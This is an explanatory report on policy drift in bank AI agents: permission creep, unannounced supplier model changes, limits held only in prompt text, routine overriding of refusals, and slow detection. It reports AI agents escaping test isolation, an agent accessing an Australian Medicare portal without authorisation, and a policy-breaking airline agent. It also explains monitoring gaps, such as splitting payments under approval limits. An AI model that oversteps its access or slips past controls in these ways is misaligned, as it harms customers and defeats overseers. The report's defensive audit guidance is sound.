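Permissions tend to grow because people complain immediately when an agent lacks access it needs, but not when it has access it doesn't need. For example, an invoice agent can't open a supplier's spreadsheet while a customer is waiting, so an engineer gives it a tool that runs programs. The engineer plans to remove the tool on Friday, but nobody complains when it stays, and it is still there months later. The approval on file still describes an agent that can only read invoices and propose payments.

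The surveys don't measure how often deployed behaviour departs from written policy, but British regulators have seen conditions that could allow it. Many firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey reported human approval and review before deployment, but far fewer reported continuing monitoring or periodic review. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes firms that added governance only after deployment or didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

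An assessor can detect a departure from policy by comparing the permissions that somebody approved with those in the live system. Every extra permission should have a dated change request with a name on it. The assessor should then check whether anyone reconsidered the agent's risk rating when its permissions changed. An agent rated low-risk because it could only draft payments shouldn't keep that rating once it can also send them.

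Expiry dates help limit excess permissions. If an engineer gives an agent access to a tool and that access lapses after seven days, anyone who still needs it has to ask again, and unneeded access ends without anyone having to remove it.

### A supplier changes the product

A bank's agent may change even when the bank itself changes nothing. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* summarises advice from the law firm Polsinelli, which warns that an existing supplier can add AI features, switch the underlying model or introduce agents that interact with the bank's systems, all under a contract signed before those changes. For example, a bank's purchasing department may have reviewed a supplier when it sold the bank a bookkeeping program. If an update then adds an assistant that can change account records, there is no new purchase to trigger another review.

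British financial firms rely heavily on third-party AI systems, which are the most likely to change without the firms' involvement and which firms tend to understand least. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, third-party systems made up 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. For systems they had built themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

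Polsinelli recommends contract terms that require notice of material changes and incidents and give the bank audit rights. A notice clause works only if the supplier agrees that a change is material, so the bank also needs its own way to detect changes. The simplest way is to check the model version and tool names in each day's traces against the approved version and tool list. Some suppliers alter the model without changing its version name, and this check would miss those changes.

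The gate's refusals can reveal such a change. Suppose the gate normally refuses 2% of the invoice agent's 10,000 calls a day, or 200. If calls were independent, the standard deviation would be

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

so on about 19 days in 20 the count would fall between 172 and 228. A jump to 300 on a day when the bank changed nothing would be a good reason to telephone the supplier. (Real payments come in clusters, so the bank should work out the normal range from its own past counts.) A fall to 100 also deserves a call. The new model may be better behaved, or it may be getting payments past the gate in some way that the old one didn't.

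### A policy that exists only as prompt text

Some limits are written into the agent's prompt but never enforced in software. For example, a compliance officer might write "never pay a new account without checking with the customer", an engineer might paste the sentence into the prompt, and both might record the requirement as done. A review of documents can easily miss this gap because the policy, the prompt and the compliance checklist all match. The limit holds only as long as the model follows the instruction. Yu and colleagues' airline agent broke its policy in about two-thirds of its state-changing calls when only instructions restrained it.

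The prompt also changes for reasons unrelated to compliance. The product team shortens it to save money or rewrites it to make the agent friendlier, and in the process removes a sentence that implemented a legal requirement. The removal triggers no alert because the agent makes different tool calls but produces no errors.

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish an agent's access to a system from its authority to use it, and to back written instructions with permissions, approval gates and logs. An assessor can test whether an agent's access exceeds its authority by sending a forbidden call directly to the payment tool in a copy of the live system, using the agent's credentials but bypassing the model. If the tool accepts `pay(account="9046", amount=4800)`, only the prompt was preventing the agent from making that payment.

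An assessor can partly test whether a policy is enforced by searching the records of the agent's tool calls. For each sentence of the policy, the assessor asks for the rule that enforces it and the last call that rule refused. If a rule has never refused a call, the agent may never have attempted what the rule prohibits, or the rule may not be connected to the live system. Sending one call that the rule should refuse would show whether it works.

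### Exceptions that become routine

The last cause is that reviewers override more refusals over time, which can happen without any change to the agent, the prompt or the software. Suppose most of the 200 payments the gate refuses each day are false blocks. Reviewing all 200 at two minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. In January the reviewer phones customers and overrides 10 refusals a day. By June she has learned that nearly all the refused payments are harmless, and she overrides 190 a day. The policy still forbids payments to unknown accounts, but the bank makes 190 of them every day with her signed approval.

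If 95% of the refusals are mistaken, she is right to override most of them, and the rule is at fault. But a fraudulent payment among the 200 now has a good chance of going through with the rest. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to maintain meaningful human oversight and not treat it as box-ticking. The UiPath executive argues in TechRadar that a reviewer may not know which systems the agent used or what it has already done, and so may approve a plausible recommendation without checking it. This is an opinion from a company that sells tools for seeing what agents do, but it fits the experiments on radiologists and drug alerts.

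An assessor can plot the share of refusals that staff override each month, for each rule and each reviewer. Signs to look for include a steady rise in that share, identical reasons pasted into hundreds of records, and payments just below the approval limit. For example, if the limit is 5,000 dollars, the agent or a clerk can pay a customer's 12,000-dollar debt in three payments of 4,000 without needing approval or leaving an entry in the override log.

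The best fix is usually to change the rule openly. If the bank is willing to pay a certain kind of new supplier, compliance staff should write that into the policy and the gate that enforces it, so that refusals become rare enough to deserve attention. Hong Kong's regulator similarly wants controls in proportion to an application's permissions and potential impact, and doesn't ask for a person to approve every action.

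### What American banks changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Several large and mid-sized American banks then set up teams to find out whether their own agents could do something similar. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report of 23 November, describes their response, citing unnamed banking and industry sources.

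According to these sources, the banks restricted agents' credentials and system access, and separated agents from critical systems. They put passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did. They added agents to the identity and access programmes that cover employees, and are studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. One source said the July incidents showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent.

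The banks also limited how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do. These limits are crude, but applying them doesn't require understanding the agent's intentions. The invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a day, or about 7 a minute. If a person must renew its credentials every half hour, a fault can affect about 210 payments before the next renewal gives someone a chance to check. Without any expiry, a fault that starts on Friday evening can affect more than 20,000 payments by Monday morning.

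Stopping an agent is also a problem, because the bank may have come to depend on it. The banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had started, and are testing backup arrangements for work such as loan processing and fraud detection. Polsinelli says the bank should also check that it can suspend the agent while preserving the prompts and logs that explain what happened.

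Reuters reported that such incidents had not so far affected any bank. This is only limited reassurance, because the statement comes from people in the industry, nobody has published test results for the new controls, and a bank can report only the incidents it has noticed.

### The delay between an action and its discovery

An incident in Australia shows how long noticing can take. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about its response, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* compiled a timeline:

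| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
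| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

(Some reports date the access to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

The harm appears to have been small. The government called the impact low, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that neither the government nor OpenAI found any sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the case is weak evidence of how often a bank's or clinic's agent would do the same.

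OpenAI had records of what its agent did, but detected the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack had become public. Detection took 54 days, and might have taken much longer without that unrelated event. Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology.

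Services Australia hadn't found the access either. After OpenAI's email arrived, its staff went through their logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's message. Both organisations had the evidence, but neither had a routine check that would have found it in June.

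At a bank, daily reconciliation should catch an unauthorised payment by the next morning, but an agent that reads records without authorisation could go undetected for months unless somebody also checks the access logs. If a fault in the invoice agent took 54 days to find, it could affect up to 540,000 payments.

Reviewing old records is also expensive. The week before Kwon's hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. A bank's traces would be a tiny fraction of that, but running the rules on them every night still costs less than reconstructing a year of activity afterwards.

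Regulators are starting to ask for earlier warning. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents. Britain's FCA expects firms to report serious AI failures and near misses under its existing incident rules, according to Legal 500. A payment to a thief's account that the gate blocked at the last moment would presumably count as a near miss, so a British bank that discards its records of refused tool calls may be discarding something it has to report.

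### When a firm's claims don't match its product

Firms can also misdescribe an AI system to their customers. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is a statement that the model has made up. The two limits are the same number written in two ways.)

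After an investigation, the Texas attorney general alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The Texas Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) says that at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to the company, Pieces, in real time. Pieces settled in September 2024 and paid nothing, and no court ruled on whether the figures were true. Healthcare Dive reports that the company denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* (2024), a law firm's commentary, notes that the settlement set stricter requirements for the company's future marketing and that Texas did not need a new AI law to obtain it.

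A hospital could have questioned Pieces' claims using the same rule of three applied to the auditor's sample. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a supplier needs about 300,000 independent cases with no severe errors. At five minutes a case, the review would take 25,000 hours. Pieces may have used another method, but a buyer who knew this calculation would at least have asked which. The buyer should also ask what the 100,000 refers to. For 200-word summaries, one error per 100,000 words means one in every 500 summaries.

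Pieces' product wrote summaries and didn't act through tools, so this isn't a precedent about tool-use limits. But a supplier that promises "our agent can't make an unauthorised payment" is making the same type of claim, and consumer-protection law may treat it the same way. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA's October paper also criticises firms that exaggerate the accuracy or reliability of their AI. A firm can mislead unintentionally, as Knight's chief executive did when he signed a certificate that nobody had checked against the rule.

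### Whether existing controls already cover agents

Many regulators and lawyers think firms need no new kind of control for agents. Banks have long limited what clerks and programs can do, and the law already makes them answerable for both. City AM's *AI could trigger a PPI level scandal in 'two weeks'* (2026) reports that the FCA has said its current regime has "enough regulatory bite". Its data chief, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters in December 2025 that it would apply the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty to agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar reminder a year later. In October 2026, the FCA and three other British regulators jointly stated that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

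This view is clearly right about responsibility. If the invoice agent pays a thief, the bank can't blame the agent. It is also right about most causes of drift. Unregistered systems, excess permissions, unreviewed supplier updates and approvals given without scrutiny were problems in ordinary computing long before language models, and access reviews and change control exist to deal with them. Chandrasekhar and colleagues would adapt the way companies govern employees, giving agents defined authority, testing them periodically, and suspending or removing those that overstep. American banks have been doing something similar.

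A bank's existing controls depend on conditions that may not hold for AI agents. Change control starts when the bank installs new software, but a supplier can replace a model on its own servers without the bank installing anything. Staff controls rely partly on people fearing dismissal and asking a colleague when an instruction looks odd. An agent may do neither, and it can repeat a mistake thousands of times before the monthly review. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The compliance company Zango, which interviewed 27 senior leaders in British finance, warned that traditional monitoring isn't trained to flag some of AI's unintended outcomes.

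A bank can keep its existing controls, but it has to change their triggers and timing. A new model version, an edited prompt or an added tool should trigger the same review as a new program. Checks that were monthly because a clerk makes 40 payments a day should be daily for an agent that makes 10,000. There is little reason to think that most firms have made these changes, since the surveys show that they report post-launch controls least often.

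If a firm says that its existing controls are enough, an assessor can ask which of them would catch an unregistered login or an unannounced change of model, and when it last did so. If the firm has no example, the assessor can create a harmless test login that can draft a payment, leave it off the inventory, and count the days until somebody asks about it.
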